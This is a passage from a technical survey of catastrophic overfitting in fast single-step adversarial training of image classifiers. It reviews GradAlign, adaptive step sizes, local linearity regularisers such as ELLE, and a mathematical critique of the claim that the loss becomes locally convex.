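| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 47.3% | 52.1% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 38.3% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every setting, including on CIFAR-10 at 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255 under AutoAttack. Two-step PGD did not reliably prevent the collapse, and its average accuracy was low at the larger radii because some runs collapsed. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD raised the average at 16/255 from 9.9% to 29.8%. GradAlign brought no benefit where there was no risk of collapse, as on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255.

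The GradAlign penalty slows training considerably because reducing it requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, which takes a second round of backpropagation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown compared with FGSM training. Lin and colleagues timed an epoch at 36 seconds, against 11 for FGSM and 59 for ten-step PGD. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found GradAlign both slower and less robust than seven-step PGD. GradAlign took 13.6 hours and reached 31.7% robust accuracy, while PGD took 11.1 hours and reached 40.5%.

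### High losses partway along the step

Gradient alignment compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point, so it gives little information about the line that FGSM follows. Kim and colleagues examined that line by testing 100 step lengths between zero and ε for each image. They considered only the images that the network classified correctly both with no step and with a full step, and defined distortion as the share of these that it misclassified somewhere in between. The one-dimensional example would count as distorted if its starting margin were 1.9 instead of 2, because the margin would then be negative between x = 0.475 and x = 0.525.

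Kim and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network through 200 epochs of FGSM training with random starts at 8/255. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, the same epoch that accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed. It disappeared at around epoch 45, and the network became robust again. Shortly after epoch 70, both problems returned and lasted for the rest of training. Networks trained with two-step PGD never showed distortion.

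Other measurements also show that, after training collapses, perturbations inside the ball can do more harm than those at its edge. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that small FGSM perturbations fool a collapsed network more often than large ones. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), the loss after the collapse was highest in the middle of the allowed range. That paper also split CIFAR-10 by gradient norm and found that, as the step size grew, training collapsed first on the images with large gradients. This makes sense if bending the loss surface reduces the training loss more where the slope is steep.

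Kim and colleagues blamed the failure on the step's fixed length rather than its direction. Their method keeps the FGSM direction but divides the step into c equal parts. It trains on the shortest of the resulting perturbations that fools the network, or on the full step if none does. This requires extra forward passes but no extra gradient computations. With c = 3, robust accuracy was 33.9% after 3.9 hours of training, compared with 0.1% after 3.2 hours for random-start FGSM and 36.0% after 4.5 hours for two-step PGD.

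They also tested whether their method works merely because its average perturbation starts small and grows during training. As a control, they gave ordinary single-step training the same average perturbation length at every epoch, but applied it equally to all images. Training still collapsed, so the length has to suit the individual image. Teymourian and colleagues list adaptive step sizes among the main families of remedies.

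### Adversarial examples that lower the loss

If the loss surface bends enough, the attack can reduce the loss. Moving the kink in the one-dimensional example from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the margin at x = 1 to 2.8, and the loss there is 0.059, less than half the clean loss of 0.127. Lin and colleagues call such cases abnormal adversarial examples. Because they used random starts, they compared the loss after the step with the loss at the random starting point x + η rather than the clean loss.

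In FGSM training with random starts at 16/255, a few abnormal examples existed well before robust accuracy collapsed, and the loss around them was visibly less linear than around other images. Their number rose 19-fold at epoch 9, when the collapse began, and an epoch later it was about 66 times the earlier level. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight updates within a single epoch.

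Lin and colleagues suspect that training on abnormal examples bends the loss surface further, which produces more of them. Leaving these examples out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. This supports the idea that abnormal examples speed up the collapse, but it also shows that something else drives it. Penalising only the number of abnormal examples and the drop in their loss was not enough either, and robust accuracy stayed at zero. It reached 23.9% when the penalty also limited how far the perturbation moves the logits of abnormal examples. This penalty added only 0.2 seconds to an 11-second epoch. Lin and colleagues found abnormal examples in multi-step training too, so a network can have a few of them without collapsing.

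### How the weights move during the collapse

All these studies examine the loss as a function of the input. Pan examined the path of the weights and did so at a much finer time scale. Pan trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches, together with an exponential moving average of its weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the network changed as follows:

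| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights barely took part. Over the same period, their robust accuracy stayed at 44–46% and their cosine at 0.75–0.83. (Pan first recomputed the network's normalisation statistics for each test, since averaged weights with outdated statistics perform at chance level.)

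Pan then evaluated the network along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at every point. Twelve such lines covered the period around the collapse. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level along all of them. On the lines that ended in a collapsed network, the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy, mostly in about the last third of the line. Pan concludes that the objective does almost nothing to pull the weights back and that noise in the updates makes them drift away.

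The flat path is strong evidence that the training loss does not distinguish a robust network from a collapsed one, as in the one-dimensional example, where a flat margin and a bent one give the same loss at x = 1. It is weaker evidence that the weights drifted under noise, because a straight line between two points does not show why the weights took the route they did. The line also starts from averaged weights, which may already have a lower loss than the current weights had before the collapse. A doubling of FGSM accuracy, like the one Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed, suggests that collapse can also lower the training loss.

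Another reason for doubt comes from Pan's remedy, which resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. This worked when added to a more elaborate single-step method. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, though Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. On plain FGSM training, where Pan had measured the drift, the resets did no better than just using the averaged weights. Pan explains that plain FGSM pushes the weights persistently in one direction, which noise would not do, and eventually shifts the average too.

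The change was also spread widely through the network. Pan restored the parts that accounted for the top 20% of the change to their values before the collapse, but robust accuracy rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% in the healthy network. Collapse caused by a single filter, as in the four-filter network, therefore seems to be specific to very small networks.

### Cause, warning sign or definition

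The collapse itself partly consists of non-linearity. FGSM falls short of the maximum loss by at most twice the largest linearity error, so if the PGD loss exceeds the FGSM loss by G, the linearity error is at least G/2 somewhere in the ball. A network that resists FGSM but fails against PGD has such a gap on many images, so its loss cannot be close to linear. The simultaneous falls in alignment and PGD accuracy are therefore nearly the same observation. The same is true of Kim and colleagues' distortion, which directly counts images with a harmful interior point.

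In Pan's finer measurements, the cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robust accuracy collapsed. This drop gives advance warning, but it is far too brief to show up in a log with one entry per epoch. Standard statistical warning signals, applied to published training curves, appeared before only 3 of 11 collapses.

Curvature starts to rise even earlier, but it does so both in networks that later fail and in networks that don't. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) tracked the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. It rose steeply in the first epochs under both FGSM and PGD training. Under PGD it then levelled off, while under FGSM it exploded, and in one experiment it ended 100 times higher.

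Interventions can test whether non-linearity causes the collapse. The most direct one is GradAlign, which acts on gradient alignment and prevents the collapse. With a small λ, some runs collapse and others survive, as one would expect if alignment matters. The penalty also changes the weights in other ways, but FGSM training with the curvature penalty from CURE survives too, which makes a side effect specific to GradAlign less likely. Kim and colleagues prevent the collapse without a penalty, by training on the harmful points inside the ball. Together, these results suggest a feedback loop in which the loss surface becomes non-linear, the single-step attack misses the non-linearity, and training then does not correct it.

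To investigate what makes the loss start to curve, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a faint pattern of per-pixel strength β to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. At ε = 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training did not collapse on the original images, but it did on the modified images, and only when β was close to ε. Much weaker patterns were not useful enough to learn, and much stronger ones were sufficient for robust classification by themselves. At intermediate strengths, a robust network had to combine the pattern with the image content, and the curvature increased as the network learned to do so.

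A control experiment removed from the images everything that overlapped with the patterns, so the network could classify by either the images or the patterns without combining them. Curvature stayed low, and no run collapsed. This is good evidence that the data can trigger the process. It is less certain that ordinary images trigger it in the same way, although curvature on unmodified CIFAR-10 followed the same two phases. Filtering fine detail out of the CIFAR-10 images prevented the collapse at 8/255, giving a robust accuracy of 47.0% instead of zero, but did not prevent it at 16/255.

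Non-linearity does not explain why a collapsed network is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kim and colleagues measured 95.1% on FGSM images and 84.5% on clean ones. If the attack had merely stopped working, the two accuracies should be about equal. The perturbation must be revealing the correct label, which is possible because FGSM uses that label to compute it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) bases its explanation on this kind of shortcut. It compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger and neglects the content of the image.

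## Training the loss to be linear

If single-step training fails because the loss stops being linear, one remedy is to make linearity part of the training objective. GradAlign does this by penalising changes in the gradient's direction. A year earlier, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) had penalised the linearity error directly.

### The largest linearity error in the ball

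Qin and colleagues measured how far a loss is from linear by

γ(ε, x) = max_{‖δ‖≤ε} |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|,

the largest linearity error anywhere in the perturbation ball. They estimated it with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the linearity error, so their values are lower bounds on the true maximum.

Wide residual networks were trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, several times the loss from random guessing. With four or more, it was around 0.1. Robust accuracy was zero with one or two steps, 45.9% with four and 46.1% with sixteen.

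A small γ also limits the damage an attacker can do. Adding and subtracting g·δ gives

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = g·δ + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ].

The term in brackets is at most γ in absolute value, so by the triangle inequality

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x).

The loss can therefore rise only through its slope or through non-linearity. In the one-dimensional example with a kink at 0.5, the linearity error reaches its maximum of 0.477 at x = 1. Penalizing γ thus discourages the bend, which FGSM training does not do.

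### The local linearity regulariser

Qin and colleagues turned the bound into a training objective,

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ*|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearity error, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient g at the clean images.
2. Start δ at a random point in the box and take a few gradient steps that increase the linearity error, projecting back into the box after each one.
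3. Evaluate the objective with the resulting δ as δ*.
4. Differentiate the objective with respect to the weights and update them.

This method directly minimises the loss only on clean examples, whereas PGD training minimises it on adversarial ones. δ* can even be a point where the loss is lower than predicted, as in the one-dimensional example.

The method needs a smooth loss, so Qin and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), which smooths the ReLU's kink at zero. Step 4 differentiates g with respect to the weights, and in a ReLU network that derivative does not account for the jumps in g when a unit switches on or off.

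They also argued that penalising γ could be enough by itself. For the cross-entropy loss, they proved that

|g·δ| ≤ √(2(γ + r)/p_y),

where r is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the logits as linear. The idea is that cross-entropy bends when the logits change, so a loss with very little curvature cannot have much slope either. Suppose p_y = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and r is negligible. The slope then adds at most 0.47, and the loss can rise from 0.11 to at most 0.68, just below the log 2 at which an error becomes possible. In practice, the slope term still helped. Without it, robust accuracy fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

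### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 for a 28-layer network with softplus activations. The multi-targeted attack targets every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the difference between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images.

| Training method | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
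|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| Local linearity regulariser | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

PGD training has the highest accuracy under the weaker attack, but it loses 5.2 points under the stronger one, while the regularised network loses only 1.9. The smaller drop would be expected if the regularised network's loss is closer to linear. Softplus accounts for some of the improvement over earlier published results. On a 40-layer network, replacing ReLU with softplus raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 46.9% to 49.8%, though it made almost no difference to TRADES.

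On ImageNet at 4/255, the regulariser needed only two search steps, compared with 30 for PGD training. Training a 152-layer network took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The regularised network had higher robust accuracy (47.0% against 39.7%) and higher clean accuracy (72.7% against 69.2%). Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images, but sampling error is too small to explain the 7-point gap in robust accuracy. The saving in steps did not extend to their main CIFAR-10 results, for which they used 10 or 15.

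They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with very short searches, penalising only γ. Robust accuracy was 44.5% with two steps, compared with zero for two-step PGD training, but only 1.6% with one step. The regulariser therefore reduced the computation needed for adversarial training, but did not make single-step training work. Finding the largest linearity error is also a maximisation over the ball, and a search that is too weak can miss the non-linearity, just as FGSM does.

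### ELLE

Like GradAlign, the local linearity regulariser has to differentiate the input gradient, which makes each weight update slow. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ELLE, which avoids this differentiation by using the fact that a linear function's value at a point between two others is a weighted average of its values at those two.

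For each image, ELLE draws two random points a and b from the box and a random α between 0 and 1, and sets c = (1 − α)a + αb. The penalty is

E = [ℓ(c) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b)]²,

which it multiplies by λ and adds to the ordinary FGSM training loss. This takes three extra forward passes and more memory, but no gradient of a gradient. A 30-epoch CIFAR-10 run took 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for FGSM and 15.9 for GradAlign.

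A Taylor expansion around c shows what E measures. With v = a − b, the first-order terms cancel and leave

ℓ(c) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b) ≈ −½α(1 − α) vᵀHv,

with an error of third order in v. ELLE therefore penalises the squared curvature along a random line through the box, where Qin and colleagues search for the worst point.

In high dimensions, a random line can easily miss the direction in which the loss curves most. If H has a single large eigenvalue, then on CIFAR-10 a perturbation of length ε√d along its eigenvector gives a δᵀHδ about 4,600 times the average of vᵀHv over random lines. This may partly explain why ELLE needs such a large λ. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend 4,000 to 20,000. At 1,000, some of their CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed, and at 100,000 robust accuracy fell at small radii. Teymourian and colleagues warn that too high a value can cause numerical overflow in the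 weights. They used 1,000 in their comparison, which may put ELLE at a disadvantage.

Random lines also seem a poor substitute for adversarial examples. On SVHN at 12/255, ELLE reached 32.2% robust accuracy with FGSM examples and 5.1% without them. Qin and colleagues got 49.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by penalising only γ, without any adversarial examples. The settings differ, but the contrast suggests that a linearity penalty alone produces robustness only if it targets the directions an attacker would use. ELLE probably helps mainly by keeping the FGSM examples strong.

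ELLE's penalty is also not always needed. During the first 15 epochs of one experiment, E was ten times higher under plain FGSM training than with ELLE, yet plain FGSM had not collapsed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore added an adaptive version, ELLE-A, which starts with λ = 0. It raises λ to its maximum whenever E is more than two standard deviations above its past average, then lets λ decay.

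### Other ways to reduce curvature

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measure the linearity error only at a single-step perturbation. They add this error to both the training loss and the attack's objective, which steers the attack toward points that violate linearity. They also keep the training loss from falling below a fixed floor, to limit overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method reached 50.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 45.8% under AutoAttack. Without the floor, accuracy was 49.6% and 44.3%. Their theoretical argument is less convincing, because it bounds the higher-order terms by treating them as negligible.

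Other methods penalise the input Hessian directly. In *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) proved a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. The bound shrinks as the gradient or the curvature of the margin grows. Their method penalises both, and finds the direction of greatest curvature with ten steps of Hessian-vector products. It beat a gradient-only penalty on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, but mostly fell short of adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) instead minimise an upper bound on the maximum of the second-order Taylor expansion over the ball. Computing time is the main obstacle for such methods. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) reduce it in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* with the Lanczos algorithm, a fast way to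 estimate extreme eigenvalues.

A network's activation function also affects its curvature. For a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ · σ(W₁x), the input Hessian is

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the curvature scales with the activation's second derivative σ″. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, replaced ReLU with SiLU, x · sigmoid(x), and trained with ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. Almost all of this came from lower training accuracy, since test accuracy was 49.3% with ReLU and 48.9% with SiLU. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, SiLU raised final test accuracy from 18.8% to 24.3%, but stopping the ReLU run early gave 25.9%. Low curvature seems to be an alternative to early stopping here, not an improvement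 on it.

### Upward and downward curvature cost the same

To second order, the linearity error at δ is |½δᵀHδ|, and

|½ δᵀHδ| = |½ δᵀ(−H)δ|.

The penalty does not change if H is replaced with −H, which turns every upward curve into a downward one of the same strength. ELLE squares the error, which removes its sign. CURE and the penalty of Mustafa and colleagues take a norm, which also removes the sign. GradAlign's penalty stays the same on average, because its random points η and −η are equally likely.

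FGSM's success depends heavily on the sign of the loss's deviation from linearity. On the interval from −1 to 1, the convex loss 0.5t + t² and the concave loss 0.5t − t² have the same slope at t = 0 and the same absolute linearity error, t². FGSM steps to t = 1 on both. It reaches the maximum of the convex loss, 1.5, but on the concave loss it ends at −0.5, below the starting value of zero. A linearity penalty reduces the curvature of both losses equally, although FGSM fails only on the concave one.

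These penalties therefore cannot distinguish a loss whose input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, as Mehouachi and Jabari assume, from one with the opposite curvature. ELLE computes the information needed to tell them apart, because its error before squaring is never positive for a convex loss and never negative for a concave one.

### Is linearity necessary?

Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. Their evidence is limited to a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 16/255 and tested on 1,000 images with ten-step PGD, which can overstate robustness. Robust accuracy also dipped and then rose again, so it is debatable whether the network avoided catastrophic overfitting or recovered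 from it.

FGSM can find the exact maximum of a very non-linear loss, as it does in logistic regression. In the one-dimensional example, FGSM fails when the margin includes the ReLU term and succeeds when that term is removed, which makes the margin linear. But removing the term also raises the linearity error γ from 0.48 to 1.52, so γ is larger on the problem that FGSM solves. One way to avoid this mismatch is to train for linearity in the network's output instead of its loss. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) does this with a training objective that requires the output to change in proportion to the distance moved along the perturbation.

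An experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues also suggests that FGSM can work without full linearity. They replaced one of ELLE's two random points with the FGSM example, so the penalty applied only to lines ending at that example. They constructed a function with a kink that this penalty misses completely, and FGSM still finds the function's maximum. In training on CIFAR-10, the weaker penalty prevented the collapse at λ = 1,000 and 5,000.

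Pan's remedy, resetting the weights to their running average, is harder to interpret. It contains no explicit linearity penalty, but the underlying training method penalises differences between the logits on clean and perturbed images, which discourages both slope and curvature along the attack. Without the resets, this penalty did not reliably prevent the collapse. The result shows that training can stay stable without a term that enforces linearity, though the networks that did not collapse may well have been close to linear anyway.

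### What forced linearity costs

A network that ignores its input has a perfectly linear loss. Abad Rocamora and colleagues got such a network when they trained with a strong GradAlign penalty at 26/255. It gave constant predictions and had 10% accuracy. Its linearity error went to zero, as expected, but GradAlign's own measure showed almost complete misalignment, because the direction of a vanishing gradient is essentially arbitrary.

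Milder penalties also push the logits to change less around each image, because cross-entropy is curved even when the logits are linear. This does little harm if the ball is small, and the networks of Qin and colleagues had higher clean accuracy than PGD-trained ones on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on ImageNet at 4/255. On ImageNet at 16/255, however, their clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for PGD training, and robust accuracy was about 6% for both. Qin and colleagues suspect that this radius is too large, since the attacks visibly added parts of other objects to the images.

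Compared with ordinary training, every robust method gives up some clean accuracy, and it is difficult to say how much of that is due to linearity. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports ELLE's linearity error for three ImageNet models:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Mean linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0036 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.000019 |
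| PGD, 3 steps | 77.2% | 56.2% | 0.0000082 |

The gradient penalty reduced the linearity error almost 200-fold without targeting curvature. Both robust models lost about 7 points of clean accuracy, so this drop is not specific to methods that enforce linearity.

The drop in accuracy is clearer when researchers make the network itself more linear. Linearity grafting replaces some non-linear neurons with linear ones, which makes robustness easier to prove. In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), an existing version of grafting lowered the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 80.6% to 73.9%, and a new version lowered it to 70.4%. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 fell from 69.7% to 62.5% and 59.0%, respectively. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier could prove the prediction correct throughout the ball, rose from 2.6% to 44.7% and 46.0%.

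Too little curvature in the activation function can also reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this curvature across three adversarial training methods and found that AutoAttack accuracy was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. They attribute the decline below 4 to the network being unable to represent sufficiently complex functions. By this measure, softplus (0.25) and SiLU (0.5) are much too smooth. However, their results provide little evidence about how linear the loss should be in the input, because they ran each setting only once and attribute the decline above 10 to the curvature of the loss in the weights.

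## The case that the loss becomes locally convex

Mehouachi and Jabari replace the assumption of local linearity with local convexity, which allows any amount of upward curvature but no downward curvature. According to them, the loss of an untrained network is not locally convex, but it becomes so within a few epochs of training.

Where the loss is not locally convex, the argument relies on local linearity instead. This works only if "linear" means approximately linear, because an exactly linear loss would also be convex. A loss with slight downward curvature, for example, is not convex, but a linear function can still fit it well.

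### The loss surfaces

Mehouachi and Jabari trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ℓp-FGSM, their own single-step method, and plotted the loss around several training images after one epoch and after ten. Each plot shows a plane through one image, spanned by the eigenvectors of the input Hessian at that image with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. They conclude from the change between the two epochs that training induces local convexity. They report no count of negative eigenvalues at either epoch, so the plots are the only empirical evidence for this claim.

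The axes are well chosen because the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the direction of least curvature at the image. If the loss doesn't curve downwards along that axis, it doesn't curve downwards in any direction of the 3,072-dimensional input space. A plane through two random directions would be a much weaker test. But this reasoning applies only at the image itself. Elsewhere in the ball, the direction of least curvature can be different, and a two-dimensional plot doesn't show it.

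A surface can also look convex because it has become flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew similar plots before and after adversarial training, using the normal to the decision boundary and a random direction as axes, and described the result as "linear-like". Training that shrinks all curvature moves the negative eigenvalues towards zero, and slightly negative curvature is hard to tell from zero by eye.

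### Why the loss is convex within each linear region

The theoretical case for convexity is better than the plots, at least at first sight. It starts with the logits. The second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of softmax probabilities. For any vector a,

aᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)a = Σ_k p_k a_k² − (Σ_k p_k a_k)².

This is the variance of a random number that takes the value a_k with probability p_k, and a variance is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in the logits.

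*Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) also bounds the curvature from above. In row k of the matrix, the diagonal entry is p_k(1 − p_k), and the absolute values of the other entries add up to the same amount. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, which uses these row sums to locate eigenvalues, no eigenvalue exceeds the largest value of 2p_k(1 − p_k) over all rows. This bound is at most 0.5, and it falls to about 0.02 when the network gives one class a probability of 99%.

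The next step is from the logits to the input. Each ReLU in a network is either on or off. If one fixes which are on, only affine operations remain (linear maps plus constants). Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, wrote this out for fully connected networks. With two hidden layers, the logits are Vx + b, where b is a constant vector and

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

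The W's are the weight matrices, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one. The inputs that share an on–off pattern form a polytope called a linear region, which is defined by one linear inequality per hidden unit. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended the construction to convolutions, residual connections, pooling and test-time batch normalisation. Their largest network had over 2.8 million neurons.

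A convex function of an affine function is convex, so the loss of a ReLU network is convex inside every linear region, for any weights, including random ones. If a perturbation ball lay inside a single region, the loss would be convex over the whole ball. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found many of them on the line from an image to its FGSM example.

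This is why, at almost every input, the exact input Hessian of a ReLU network has no negative eigenvalues. The proof in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* requires no assumptions about training. Computing this Hessian is also practical. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* reports decomposing the exact Hessian of a 50-layer network on an ImageNet image in about 4.2 seconds.

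This makes the plots of Mehouachi and Jabari harder to interpret. They say that standard ReLU networks develop convexity through training, but the exact Hessian of such a network has no negative eigenvalues at any epoch, even before the first weight update. Its smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, and thousands of perpendicular directions share that value, so the choice of one of them as the second axis is arbitrary. Finite differences can give negative values because they also pick up kinks. If training makes the loss of a ReLU network convex, the change has to happen at the borders between regions.

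### Kinks can bend the loss either way

At such a border the slope of the loss jumps. Write e_k for the error on class k, which is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. If someone moves along a straight line and the slope of logit k changes by s_k at the border, the slope of the loss changes by

Σ_k e_k s_k.

Convexity requires that this sum is never negative. The architecture does not ensure this, because the sign of each s_k depends on the weights that lead from the switching unit to the output.

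The one-dimensional example of FGSM's failure had the margin 2 − 4x + 8·max(0, x − 0.5). The slope of its loss jumps from 2 to −2 at the kink, which creates a sharp peak. The loss has a positive second derivative on both sides of the kink, so it is convex in each region, but the peak makes it non-convex over the ball. Changing the sign of one weight, so that 8 becomes −8, makes the slope jump from 2 to 6 instead, and the loss is then convex everywhere.

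### The input Hessian in logit form

Mehouachi and Jabari give a second reason to expect convexity, which also applies to networks with smooth activations. It rests on splitting the input Hessian into two parts. By the chain rule, the input gradient is a sum of logit gradients weighted by the errors:

g = Σ_k e_k ∇z_k.

Both e_k and ∇z_k depend on the input. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

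H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k e_k ∇²z_k,

where J is the matrix whose rows are the logit gradients. The part with J is called the Gauss–Newton term, and it has no negative eigenvalues because diag(p) − ppᵀ has none. The rest is the curvature of the logits themselves, weighted by the errors, and it can have either sign.

In a ReLU network, the logit curvature is zero inside each region and concentrated at the kinks, which is why the same errors e_k appear in the formula for the jump in slope. Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, could make the curvature positive sooner. A smooth activation spreads each jump over a short distance, but that alone doesn't reverse a jump with the wrong sign.

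*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* bounds the rank of the Gauss–Newton term by the number of classes. This bound can be lowered by one, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. On CIFAR-10 the rank is therefore at most 9, and the Gauss–Newton term is zero along at least 3,063 mutually perpendicular directions. For the loss to be convex, the error-weighted logit curvature must be zero or positive in all of them.

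The rank is often effectively lower still. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* proves that if a ReLU network has many classes and is almost certain of its prediction, H is close to a rank-one matrix whose eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet images, including the Hessian in an estimate of which pixels matter changed the estimate little when the network was confident and a lot when it wasn't. CIFAR-10 has just ten classes, so the theorem is only a guide there.

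The few large eigenvalues that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured are consistent with this account. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) infers from the same measurements that networks behave much like linear classifiers along most random directions. This gives little reason to treat the loss as convex, because convexity depends on the signs of the thousands of tiny eigenvalues.

### Do shrinking errors make the loss convex?

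Mehouachi and Jabari argue that the Gauss–Newton term eventually dominates, because the other term shrinks as training reduces the errors. In logit form, the errors e_k do go to zero as the network becomes certain of the correct class, but the Gauss–Newton term also goes to zero.

With two classes the calculation is short. Let m be the margin, and let σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) be the probability of the correct class. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and its input Hessian is

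H = σ(−m) · [σ(m)∇m∇mᵀ − ∇²m].

The factor σ(−m), the probability of the wrong class, multiplies the whole Hessian, so making it smaller shrinks all the eigenvalues by the same proportion and changes none of their signs. Convexity therefore requires that σ(m)∇m∇mᵀ − ∇²m has no negative eigenvalue, however small σ(−m) is. Confidence helps only by raising σ(m) from 0.5 at the decision boundary towards 1. It doesn't help in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to ∇m, because ∇m∇mᵀ is zero there. For the loss to be convex in those directions, the margin must be flat or curve downwards.

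For example, let m = c + 2x₁ + ½x₂². At x = 0 the loss has these properties:

| | Error | Slope | Upward curvature | Downward curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.071 | −0.018 |
| c = 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | −0.0003 |

The error falls by a factor of 54, but the loss is no closer to convex. The downward curvature has become negligible in absolute terms, but so has everything else that could raise the loss. The downward curvature is still about a quarter of the upward curvature and half of the slope.

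More classes don't change this. Let u = 1 − p_y be the total probability of the wrong classes, and let q_k = p_k/u be the share of wrong class k. For a direction v, let a_k = v·∇z_k be the slope of logit k and c_k = vᵀ∇²z_k v its curvature. Then

vᵀHv = u · [p_y(a_y − ā)² + Var_q(a) + c̄ − c_y],

where ā and c̄ are averages over the wrong classes with weights q_k, and Var_q(a) is the variance of their slopes with the same weights. The squared difference and the variance come from the Gauss–Newton term, while c̄ − c_y comes from the logit curvature. The factor u again multiplies both.

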